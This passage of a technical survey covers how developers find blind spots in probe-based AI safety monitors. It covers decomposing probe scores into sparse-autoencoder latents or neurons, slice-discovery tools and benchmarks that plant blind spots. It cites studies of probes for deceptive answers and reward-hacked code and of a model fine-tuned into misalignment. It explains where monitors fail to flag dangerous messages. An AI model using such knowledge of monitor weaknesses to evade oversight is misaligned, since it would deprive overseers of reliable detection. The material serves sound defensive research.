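If a probe uses the highest token score, the developer can decompose the token that produced it. Removing a latent may change which token scores highest, so the probe has to rescore every token. If the probe uses learned token weights, as the second Google DeepMind probe does, a latent can change both a token's score and its weight.

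For nonlinear probes in general, the usual approximation is

contribution of latent i ≈ f_i (d_i · ∇s(h))

where ∇s(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from h. For a linear probe the gradient is w everywhere, and the formula gives the exact answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a version of it to estimate how much each latent affects the probability of a completion. One backward pass through the model covers every latent, while exact measurement takes a separate forward pass for each, and they typically use an SAE with two million latents.

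As they point out, the approximation is only decent if the gradient stays mostly constant between the two values. It is very inaccurate on the flat part of a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. Suppose a message has a score of −6 before the sigmoid, a probability of 0.002, and one latent contributes −8. Based on the gradient, removing the latent should raise the probability by 0.02, but it actually raises it by 0.88. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path between the two values, fix this, as does decomposing the score before the sigmoid. Because a probe is tiny compared with the language model, a developer can often skip the approximation, remove the active latents one at a time and rescore. These individual effects may not add up to the total, since latents can interact in a nonlinear probe.

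### Three questions about the same latents

When somebody claims to have found "the features behind the errors", they may have answered any of three questions:

- Which latents does the probe read? The weights w·d_i answer this without any data.
- Which latents are more active on the probe's errors than on its successes? Answering this takes labelled messages but no access to w.
- Which latents drive the language model's own behaviour? Somebody has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

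A latent can be associated with missed messages, or influence the model's reply, without affecting the probe. People who write to a help desk often say thank you, so a "thanks" latent could be much more active on missed messages than on caught ones. If the probe gives that latent's direction no weight, the latent doesn't contribute to the misses. A "medical advice" latent might shape the model's whole reply and still have no connection with the probe.

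*Decodability is Not Causality* reports an experiment on the difference between what a probe reads from a model and what the model uses. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct short factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe was a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w·d_i, the dot product of the probe direction and the latent's direction. The model ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each latent's activation.

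The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100 lists shared only 12 latents, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The rank correlation over all the latents was 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order.

The researchers then removed groups of latents by subtracting f_i d_i from the layer-20 activation, let the model finish its computation, and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 of them flipped 27%. Removing groups of the same size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. The model still produced valid answers throughout, so the flips weren't a result of breaking it. The probe's own score depended more on the probe-only latents, shifting by 24% when they were removed and by 5% when the shared ones were.

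A further comparison, with 16 latents per group and five random seeds, complicates this picture:

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest by probe weight alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by model gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

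The researchers chose the group in the top row by fitting a mask that reproduces the probe's score from as few latents as possible. These latents moved the probe most and also flipped the most answers, almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction did (18.1%). The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results, since the latents that made up the probe's actual score did affect behaviour. Ranking latents by w·d_i without f_i was a poor guide to which ones affect behaviour, as it gives a high rank to latents that are rarely active. Ranking by the model's gradient alone did no better.

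Other details call for some caution. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared latents against 8.5% for probe-only ones. Removing the shared latents also did not make the model honest. Of the 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results all come from one model, one layer and one kind of task.

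A blind spot depends on the probe's score. If the template latent lowers that score by 1.8 on forms, it helps to cause the misses whether or not it affects the language model's reply. The model may answer the plea in the description field with good advice while the probe fails to flag the message. A developer therefore doesn't need experiments on the model's behaviour to repair the monitor, but does need them to change the replies.

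Dupre la Tour and Mossing had the second aim. One model they studied had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions to the same prompts. They picked 100 latents by difference in attribution between the good and bad completions, and another 100 by difference in activation between this model and a well-behaved one. More of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation could steer a model toward or away from misalignment. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

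Guo and colleagues give an example of how association misleads. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first latent has a slope of 1, so the first latent appears fully responsible for the output, even though changing it alone has no effect. Collecting more ordinary data cannot reveal the mistake, because the two activations never differ in such data.

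Guo and colleagues also compared predictions with the actual effects of removing latents in four models. Among removals that changed the answer's probability, predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and predictions from regression in 17% to 35%. Regression can score below chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and it always predicts zero for latents that are silent at the last token.

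With a linear probe, the developer can read a latent's effect on the score directly from the probe's weight vector w, rather than inferring it from data. This is an advantage over a text monitor behind a commercial interface. With such a monitor, the developer could still run the messages through an open model with an SAE and compare latents on missed and caught messages. But this would only show an association, because the developer couldn't inspect the monitor's internals to check whether it responds to the same feature.

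Probes with nearly the same accuracy can give their largest weights to different latents. *Decodability is Not Causality* also examined probes trained by logistic regression on the same task, with different penalties on large weights. All had training accuracy between 98% and 100%, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed a lot from one probe to another. With the strongest penalty, their overlap with the list from the unpenalised probe was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same list). The developer should therefore decompose the probe that is in use, and repeat the analysis after retraining even if the new probe's accuracy is the same.

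### From latents to a slice

A decomposition explains one message at a time, so to get a slice, the developer has to find what many misses have in common. The developer should compare the dangerous messages the monitor missed with the dangerous messages it caught, because comparing the misses with harmless messages would mostly return latents for danger.

For a linear probe, a natural way to rank the latents is

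Δ_i = (average f_i on missed − average f_i on caught) × (w·d_i)

These differences, plus the same difference for w·e, add up exactly to the gap in average score between missed and caught messages, so the developer can see how much of the gap each latent accounts for. A "thanks" latent with no weight in the probe has a Δ of zero, no matter how common it is among the missed messages.

Suppose the template latent is active on all 40 forms in the company's test set and on 20 other messages that use headings. The monitor missed 28 of the forms and one of the other 20. If the latent contributes −1.8 whenever it is active, its average contribution is −1.044 on the 50 missed messages and −0.059 on the 950 caught ones, so the difference, Δ, is −0.985. If missed messages score 2.8 lower than caught ones on average, this latent accounts for 35% of the gap.

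The next step is to turn the top latents into a rule. The rule "template latent active" retrieves 60 messages, of which the monitor missed 29, or 48%. Suppose a second latent, for customer service, is active on 38 of the 40 forms (27 missed) and on 2 of the other 20 messages (both caught). Requiring both latents to be active retrieves 40 messages, of which the monitor missed 27, or 67.5%. That is close to the true miss rate of 70% for forms, and the rule retrieves 38 of the 40 forms.

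This treats latents as the columns of a table, and the attribute searches of Slice Finder or SliceLine can then combine them. An SAE may have a million latents, however, so the developer has to shortlist them first, and with only 50 misses, some will make the list by chance. The developer should also read the retrieved messages before naming the slice, since the latents' labels may be wrong.

The rule also works on unlabeled messages. The company can run it on last month's traffic and have people label the matches, which finds additional dangerous forms much faster than reading messages at random.

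Matched pairs can make the comparison more precise. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared completions to the same prompt so that whatever they shared would largely cancel out. For a monitor, someone could take 30 prose messages that it caught, rewrite them as forms while keeping the wording of each plea, and compare the contributions within each pair. Topic and severity would then be the same, so most of the remaining difference would be due to the form.

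Contributions can also separate explanations that predict the same misses. If the developer inspects them token by token, the three possible causes of the missed forms leave different traces:

| Cause of the misses | What the contributions look like | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Field headings resemble routine customer service | Template latent strongly negative, distress latent as strong as in prose | More dangerous forms in the training data |
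| People write tersely in a small box | Distress latent weak even on the words of the plea | More terse examples, or a probe at another layer |
| Boilerplate dilutes the plea | Distress latent strong on a few tokens, small after averaging | A different rule for combining tokens |

In the last two cases, the cause is missing evidence for danger rather than added evidence against it. A developer who only looks for latents that are unusually active on the misses won't find this cause. Δ_i can reveal it, because Δ_i is also negative for a latent with a positive weight that is less active on missed messages.

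### What the reconstruction error can hide

Tracing errors to latents assumes that the latents carry most of what the probe responds to. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports a case where they don't, using a published probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the real activations. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 1.00 of that, or 26%, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error.

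An attribution on this probe would have looked convincing if tested only on the SAE's reconstruction, where removing the 50 latents that best explained the probe's score flipped 32.7% of its verdicts. The same removal flipped only 2.1% on the real activations, which the probe uses in practice.

A developer should first check how much w·e contributes to the score, which is easy to compute. In the ticket example it contributed −0.4, too little to change the verdict. If w·e accounts for most of the gap between missed and caught messages, the latents can't explain the blind spot, and a list of the top ones would only distract the developer.

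Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error is systematic, rather than random noise that averages out over many messages. They ran SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 token activations and tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. Broadly, they could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. The results varied by SAE, with the map explaining 15% to 72% of the variance in the vector and mostly 70% to 95% in the squared length.

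For a linear probe with weights w, if some matrix B predicts part of the error e as B h, then part of w·e equals (Bᵀw)·h, which is itself a linear score. This score can vary with a message's content, and could be consistently low on forms, without any latent reflecting it.

A larger SAE may not help much. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. So if an SAE with 16,000 latents reconstructs the forms badly, one with a million will probably also do worse on forms than on other messages. With the number of active latents fixed, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part doesn't consist of features that a larger SAE would eventually learn.

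### New combinations of features

An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well and still describe it with the wrong latents. A language model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have coordinates, so the concepts' directions overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Different sets of latents can therefore add up to the same activation.

For example, take an activation with two coordinates, where "distress" has the direction (1, 0), "form" has (0, 1) and "angry complaint" has (0.7, 0.7). A distressed message in a form might have the activation (0.7, 0.7). The SAE could encode it as 0.7 of distress plus 0.7 of form, or as one unit of angry complaint. Because the SAE is trained to use few latents, it tends to favour the second encoding. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives the message a score of 0.175 in either case. With the first encoding, the developer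 sees +0.7 from distress and −0.525 from form, and can tell that the form is offsetting most of the distress. With the second, the developer sees only +0.175 from angry complaint. Both sets of contributions add up to the correct score, so checking the sum would not reveal that the second encoding hides the distress.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when concepts appear in new combinations. They generated artificial activations from known concepts, with only a few active at a time, and withheld certain combinations from training. In the simplest version, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier trained to detect concept 1 can do well in training by tracking the concept that usually appears with it, but then fails on the new pair.

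SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. The problem could have been the encoder, which picks the active latents in a single quick step, or the dictionary of directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slow search for the best set of latents on each input, but this didn't meaningfully improve recovery of the true concepts. With the true dictionary, the same search reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the directions the SAE had learned were substantially wrong. With up to 500 concepts, an older dictionary-learning method reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but it too fell behind when there were many more.

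Real SAEs may fail in the same way, but this is less certain. On text classification with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. That order is consistent with the artificial experiments, but nobody has tested the failure itself in natural text, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts.

This possibility matters because a blind spot is often an unusual combination. Pleas for help and support tickets are both common in text, but they seldom occur together. A combination that is rare in the probe's training data may well be rare in the SAE's too, in which case the SAE is likely to give a poor description of the same message the monitor misses. If the distress latent doesn't activate on a form, the developer can't tell from the latents alone whether the model failed to represent the distress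 or the SAE failed to capture it. Training a small probe for distress on other messages and applying it to the forms provides another check, though a linear probe can also fail on new combinations.

### Neurons as the units

Several groups argued in late 2026 that interpretability may not need a learned dictionary. A language model already has natural units, the neurons in its MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time). Researchers largely gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to inputs that seem unrelated, but these groups argue that neurons are much easier to understand than this suggests.

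*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

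*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the model's computation as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel author John the Evangelist, and it adds the name "John" in both cases. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. When neurons were judged by what they add, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

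A neuron's output also matters for decomposing a probe's score. Each neuron adds its activation a_j times a fixed vector v_j to the stream of activations that runs through the model, so its direct contribution to the score of a linear probe on that stream is a_j (w·v_j), the same form as for a latent (some architectures rescale the vector first). Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. But the attention layers also add to the stream, and the developer has to account for their contribution separately.

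Sparsity matters because a list of contributions is only useful if it is short. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A full account of one score in terms of neurons could therefore be very long for the large models that companies monitor, although the few largest contributions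 might still be enough to suggest a slice.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) contains the closest test to a monitor. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text without training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore weak replacements for a probe, but they could help describe a probe's misses when the developer already has a working monitor and needs readable attributes to sort its errors by.

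## Tests with planted blind spots

A developer can check a slice that a tool reports by collecting more messages of that kind and counting how many the monitor misses. Counting the blind spots the tool failed to report is much harder, because the developer would have to think of every describable group of messages and measure the monitor on each. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically do this even for a set of photographs.

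Researchers can test a tool for finding blind spots by planting some themselves. They choose some groups, train a classifier to fail on them, run the tool on the classifier's results, and compare the slices it reports with the groups they chose. Because they know which blind spots they planted, they can calculate what share of them the tool found.

### Scoring a tool against known blind spots

Plumb and colleagues define four scores. Write B for a true blind spot and R for a reported slice, both as sets of inputs, with |R| for the number of inputs in R. Blind-spot precision is the share of the reported slice that lies in the blind spot:

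precision(R, B) = |R ∩ B| / |R|

A reported slice belongs to B if its precision is at least some threshold λ_p. A tool may split one blind spot into several slices, which a person could put back together, so blind-spot recall pools all the slices that belong to B:

recall(B) = |B ∩ (all slices that belong to B, combined)| / |B|

The tool covers B if this recall is at least a second threshold, λ_r. With M true blind spots and K reported slices,

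discovery rate = (number of true blind spots covered) / M

false discovery rate = (number of reported slices that belong to no true blind spot) / K

For example, suppose the company trains a copy of its monitor with two planted blind spots. The test set has 40 support-ticket forms and 20 messages in Spanish, and no message is both. A tool reports four slices that don't overlap:

| Reported slice | Members | Forms | Spanish | Neither | Highest precision |
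|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| B | 18 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |

With both thresholds at 0.8, slices A and B belong to the forms. Together they contain 34 of the 40 forms, a recall of 0.85, so the tool covers that blind spot. Only slice D belongs to the Spanish messages. It contains 7 of the 20, a recall of 0.35, so the tool does not cover that blind spot, and the discovery rate is 1/2. Slice C belongs to neither blind spot, so the false discovery rate is 1/4.

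The scores depend heavily on the thresholds. If both thresholds drop to 0.5, slice C also belongs to the Spanish messages, recall rises to 19/20, and the same four slices get a discovery rate of 1 and a false discovery rate of 0.

A false discovery in this sense can still be useful. Someone who read slice C would probably notice that most of it was in Spanish. A slice split evenly between forms and Spanish messages would also count as false because its precision is only 0.5 for each blind spot, even though every message in it comes from one of the two.

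### SpotCheck

Researchers can list all of a classifier's blind spots only if it has no weaknesses except the ones they planted. A classifier trained on real data nearly always has others, so Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial pictures. The classifier has to detect whether a picture contains a square. Pictures can also contain rectangles, circles or text, and they vary in colour, size, texture and background. One blind spot might be orange striped squares, with text, on a speckled background.

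The test used 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, classifier and one to three blind spots. Each blind spot was planted by giving every training picture in it the wrong label. The classifiers then had about 99% accuracy outside the blind spots and almost none inside. Each tool could report up to ten slices, and both thresholds were set to 0.8.

The researchers also ran a version with real photographs from COCO, a large public collection. The classifier had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. A blind spot might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". The fourth method in the comparison, Barlow, splits the images with a decision tree.

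| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The low false discovery rates understate what a developer should expect, because they cover only the top-ranked slices needed to reach the discovery rate and exclude configurations where the tool found nothing. If the first of ten slices covers the only blind spot, the other nine are left out, though a developer would still have to read them.

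The COCO results are much worse, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5. The best method found about half of the planted blind spots, and Spotlight found one in seven. There is no false discovery rate for COCO because a reported slice that matches no planted blind spot could still be a natural one.

The ranking of Domino and Spotlight also reversed, partly because of the embedding. Domino normally uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, which is probably better suited to photographs than to coloured shapes. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own activations instead, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. This complicates the earlier finding that outside embeddings work better. A developer whose monitor reads long logs from coding agents should check that the embedding model can handle such text.

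### What makes a blind spot hard to find

On SpotCheck, every method's discovery rate fell and false discoveries became more common as the number of blind spots rose from one to three. The decline was broadly similar on COCO, where Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier had a single broad blind spot but worse when it had several. Tests with only one planted blind spot are therefore likely to overstate a tool's performance on a real monitor, which may well have more.

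Rare blind spots are also harder to find. Plumb and colleagues defined blind spots with five to seven features, and each added feature roughly halves the number of matching pictures. All the methods except Spotlight found fewer of the rarer blind spots. On COCO, all four methods did worse on "elephants with people" than on broader groups such as "zebras".

Every method was also worse at finding blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. A text monitor could similarly miss certain requests only when they come late in a conversation, which is another reason to record position as a named attribute.

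The tools often missed true blind spots by merging several of them into one slice. Among the blind spots that PlaneSpot failed to cover, 57% of the images were in merged slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues examined ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases by eye. In eight of them, the blind spots were clearly separate in the two-dimensional map that PlaneSpot clusters, so the error came from the clustering step. An easy precaution would be to plot the errors and look at them, or to cluster a large reported slice again before naming it.

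Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In tuning runs on 20 separate configurations, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.57 when it ignored the classifier's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a weight of 0.025. Spotlight scored 0.88 with a minimum size of 1% or 2% of the data, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings had the same average but found different blind spots, so a single setting may not suit a monitor with both large and small blind spots. A company can't tune these settings on its real monitor, because it doesn't know the true blind spots.

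### dcbench and precision at ten

Eyuboglu and colleagues had taken a different approach when they introduced Domino. Their benchmark, later released in part as dcbench, has 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted failures in three ways, all modelled on cases in the literature:

- In a rare slice, a subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
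- In a correlation slice, the correct label goes along with some other attribute, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains, and the classifier fails where the two come apart.
- In a noisy-label slice, between 1% and 30% of a subgroup's training labels are wrong.

A setting counted only if the trained classifier was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice. These failures are much milder than SpotCheck's, and probably more realistic.

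The score is precision at ten, which is the share of the ten inputs most strongly belonging to a reported slice that are also in the planted slice. Each tool is scored on its best slice. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Precision at ten counts only the best slice, so a tool that returns many slices gets more chances and no penalty for the useless ones. It also ignores recall. In an example noted by Plumb and colleagues, the planted slice was people wearing glasses and Domino returned men wearing glasses. Ten images of men wearing glasses would get a perfect score, even though the result could lead a developer to suspect a gender bias that isn't there.

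The score also doesn't require the whole slice to be coherent. Of the company's 50 missed messages, 28 are forms, so a tool that listed all the misses in random order would average a precision at ten of 0.56 without grouping anything. In the benchmark, Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that only sorts examples by correct label and prediction. For a monitor, this produces one group of misses, one of false alarms and two of correct answers. This baseline beat Domino on correlation slices. Domino can still be useful, since a developer has to work out what the misses have in common, but any impressive score needs to be compared with this baseline.

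The trained classifiers also have natural weaknesses that nobody labelled, and finding one doesn't count toward a tool's score. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random, with more errors inside the planted slice than outside. Tools often scored higher on the simulated classifiers, partly because the simulated failures were also more severe.

Yu and colleagues later ran their own method, MCSD, on the 886 settings that are publicly available. MCSD is the method that rewards links between neighbours inside a slice. The results for precision at ten were:

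| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, comes last here. One likely reason is that the blind spots here are less severe. PlaneSpot uses the classifier's confidence directly, and confidence is nearly enough to identify the inputs in a blind spot when the classifier gets almost all of them wrong and almost everything else right. With an accuracy gap of 10 points, most inputs in the slice are classified correctly, so confidence is much less informative. Yu and colleagues also ran the older methods on CLIP embeddings, which PlaneSpot and Spotlight don't normally use.

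Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the benchmark. The classifier did better than its overall average on a number of the labelled "error slices", so they scored only the worst slice in each setting.

It is hard to name a best method from these results because PlaneSpot won on its designers' benchmark, Domino mostly won on its designers' benchmark, and MCSD won in a comparison its designers ran. The teams probably didn't cheat, but people understand their own method best and tend to build tests around the problem it solves.

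Yu and colleagues tested MCSD and other methods on a toxic-comment classifier, the closest thing to a safety monitor in these papers. The classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but 25.2% of those in MCSD's slice, compared with 46.3% to 56.1% in the other methods' slices. Nobody planted a failure in this classifier, so the test shows that MCSD found a region where the classifier does badly, but not how many other such regions MCSD missed.

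### Grouping errors by named concepts

All of these methods group inputs by their position in an embedding. *CB-SLICE*, presented at ICML 2026, tests whether named features work better. Its method applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts, such as "black bill" or "forest background", and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. In the paper's experiments, the second step is a single layer, much like a linear probe that takes concept predictions as input instead of activations.

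The method has three steps. It first looks for the concepts that could have caused the errors. For each misclassified input and each concept i, it computes

T_i = (1 − c_i) · D(ŷ with concept i set to 0, ŷ) + c_i · D(ŷ with concept i set to 1, ŷ)

where c_i is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the model's spread of probability over the possible answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one such spread is from another. T_i is large if fixing the concept's value would change the answer a lot. The method keeps the ten concepts with the highest average for each class.

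It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts. To describe a slice, it changes one concept at a time and picks the ones that most affect whether an input belongs to the slice.

The tests use four image datasets, each with two known error slices. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. In MetaShift, most cats appear indoors and most dogs outdoors. The classifier does badly on the exceptions in both datasets. The third dataset, CelebA, contains faces. In the fourth, MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The designers coloured most (1, 1) pairs red and made (2, 2) pairs rare, and the model fails on (2, 2) pairs and on (1, 1) pairs that aren't red.

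The first number in each cell below is precision at ten. The second is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known slice. GEORGE is an older method that clusters each class separately. These results are for models that learned the concepts first and the answer afterwards:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
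| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

CB-SLICE had the best precision at ten on three datasets and tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. When the model learned concepts and answers together, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and came first on all four datasets. Precision at ten can be misleading, however. On Waterbirds, Domino's top ten images were 72% correct, but the whole slice was only 17% correct.

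The comparison favours CB-SLICE in some ways. CB-SLICE divided the data into 7 to 16 slices for these models, while an automatic criterion gave Domino only 2 to 6, fewer than the 25 its designers had it fit. Using more slices tends to make each one purer and gives more chances to match a planted blind spot.

CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors, while the other methods have to deal with the correct answers too. The paper suggests this as a reason for CB-SLICE's lead, and its published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much it helps. On Waterbirds, the model misclassified about 31 landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Sorting the errors by correct label alone would give one group that is 90% landbirds on water and another that is 27% waterbirds on land, an average of 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.61 for MetaShift and 0.66 for MNIST-Sum.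 On the second number in the table, these groups would beat every rival method on the three datasets except GEORGE on MetaShift. CB-SLICE still does better than this sorting, so the concepts seem to help, but by less than the table suggests.

A more distinctive advantage is that the method can separate errors in recognising concepts from errors in using them. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In another, it recognised both digits of a (1, 1) pair but added them incorrectly, because such pairs were rare in training unless they were red. When a monitor misses a form of distress, a developer similarly has to work out whether the language model failed to represent the distress or the probe failed to use that representation.

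These results support the reason for using SAE latents to find blind spots, that errors are easier to group by meaningful features than by distance in an embedding, but they don't test SAEs. People chose the concepts in advance, and the model learned them from labelled examples. The list always included the attribute that defined each known slice, including "red" and the four Waterbirds backgrounds. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it may have no latent for support-ticket forms or may spread that property over several. Every error of a concept bottleneck model also passes through its concepts, whereas a probe can respond to information the SAE fails to reconstruct. Finally, CB-SLICE chose from roughly a hundred concepts on Waterbirds, while an SAE can have a million latents, many of which will correlate with the errors by chance.

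### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where objects are usually visible all at once. A monitor's failure may instead depend on one sentence in a long conversation, and none of the planted blind spots described here is of that kind.

The way SpotCheck plants a failure may also make it easier to find. To be wrong only on orange striped squares, a classifier has to recognise them. Its activations then probably separate them clearly from everything else, unlike those of a classifier that never learned to distinguish a rare subgroup. This could explain why the classifier's own activations worked well on SpotCheck but poorly on Eyuboglu and colleagues' rare slices. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots from mislabelled data differ from natural ones.

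They did try gentler methods on 50 configurations:

| Method of planting | Configurations where the classifier learned the blind spots |
|---|---|
| All labels in the blind spot wrong | 50 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 50% | 36 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 30% | 5 of 50 |
| No training pictures from the blind spot | 0 of 50 |

When Plumb and colleagues withheld the pictures, the classifier generalised from the other squares. On COCO, even wrong labels didn't always create a blind spot, and they had to drop 25 of 90 configurations. The classifiers were less likely to learn the narrower blind spots, so the remaining ones were probably easier to find than a random selection.

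However well they design the test, researchers can plant only failures they can name, while slice discovery is most valuable for finding failures nobody has thought of. A high discovery rate on planted blind spots is encouraging, but the rate could be lower for unexpected ones.

### Planting blind spots in a safety probe

The same design suits probes because they take little compute to train. The company can run its messages through the language model once, store the activations, and train hundreds of probes on different selections of them. If the messages are tagged by ten subtypes, such as support-ticket forms, Spanish messages and very long messages, there are 10 ways to choose one blind spot, 45 ways to choose two and 120 ways to choose three. A single dataset therefore gives 175 configurations, though these aren't fully independent because they share messages.

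The most natural way to plant a blind spot is to withhold one subtype from the probe's training data. It may not work, since a probe that has learned to recognise distress in prose could recognise it in a form as well. But it can work: Google DeepMind's probes, trained without long attack prompts, missed most of them. The developer therefore has to measure the miss rate on the withheld subtype, and can move to a stronger method if the gap is too small:

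| Training data for the probe | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|
| No forms at all | A format nobody anticipated |
| Many harmless forms, no dangerous ones | A format that the company has seen only in routine traffic |
| Dangerous forms, some labelled harmless | Annotators who overlook pleas in the description field |

The second method is probably the most useful. It uses only correct labels to train the probe to treat forms as harmless, and it resembles the shortcut behind the chest-drain failure.

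The planted blind spots should also vary in severity. Probes that miss 30%, 50%, 70% and 95% of the planted subtype would show how severe a blind spot has to be before each tool finds it. For every configuration, the developer should train a comparison probe on the complete data and run it on the same test messages. If the comparison probe also misses Spanish messages, that blind spot is natural, and a tool should get credit for reporting it. Some configurations should have no planted blind spot, to measure how often a tool reports slices when there is nothing new to find.

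Slice discovery and error attribution can then be compared on equal terms, with each method given the same labelled messages and allowed to report up to ten groups. For an SAE, a group is the set of messages that meet a rule such as "form template latent active", so the same formulas for precision and recall apply. The comparison should also include sorting the errors by correct label. It should include a person reading the 50 misses for an hour as well, because the company would otherwise do that.

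A test with more configurations can detect smaller differences. If a tool finds half of the planted blind spots, 25 independent trials give a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%, and 100 trials give about 40% to 60%. A company could set aside some configurations for choosing settings, such as Spotlight's minimum size, and then use those settings on the real monitor. The planted blind spots should be about as large and as severe as the ones the company is worried about, because settings that suit one size can fail on another.

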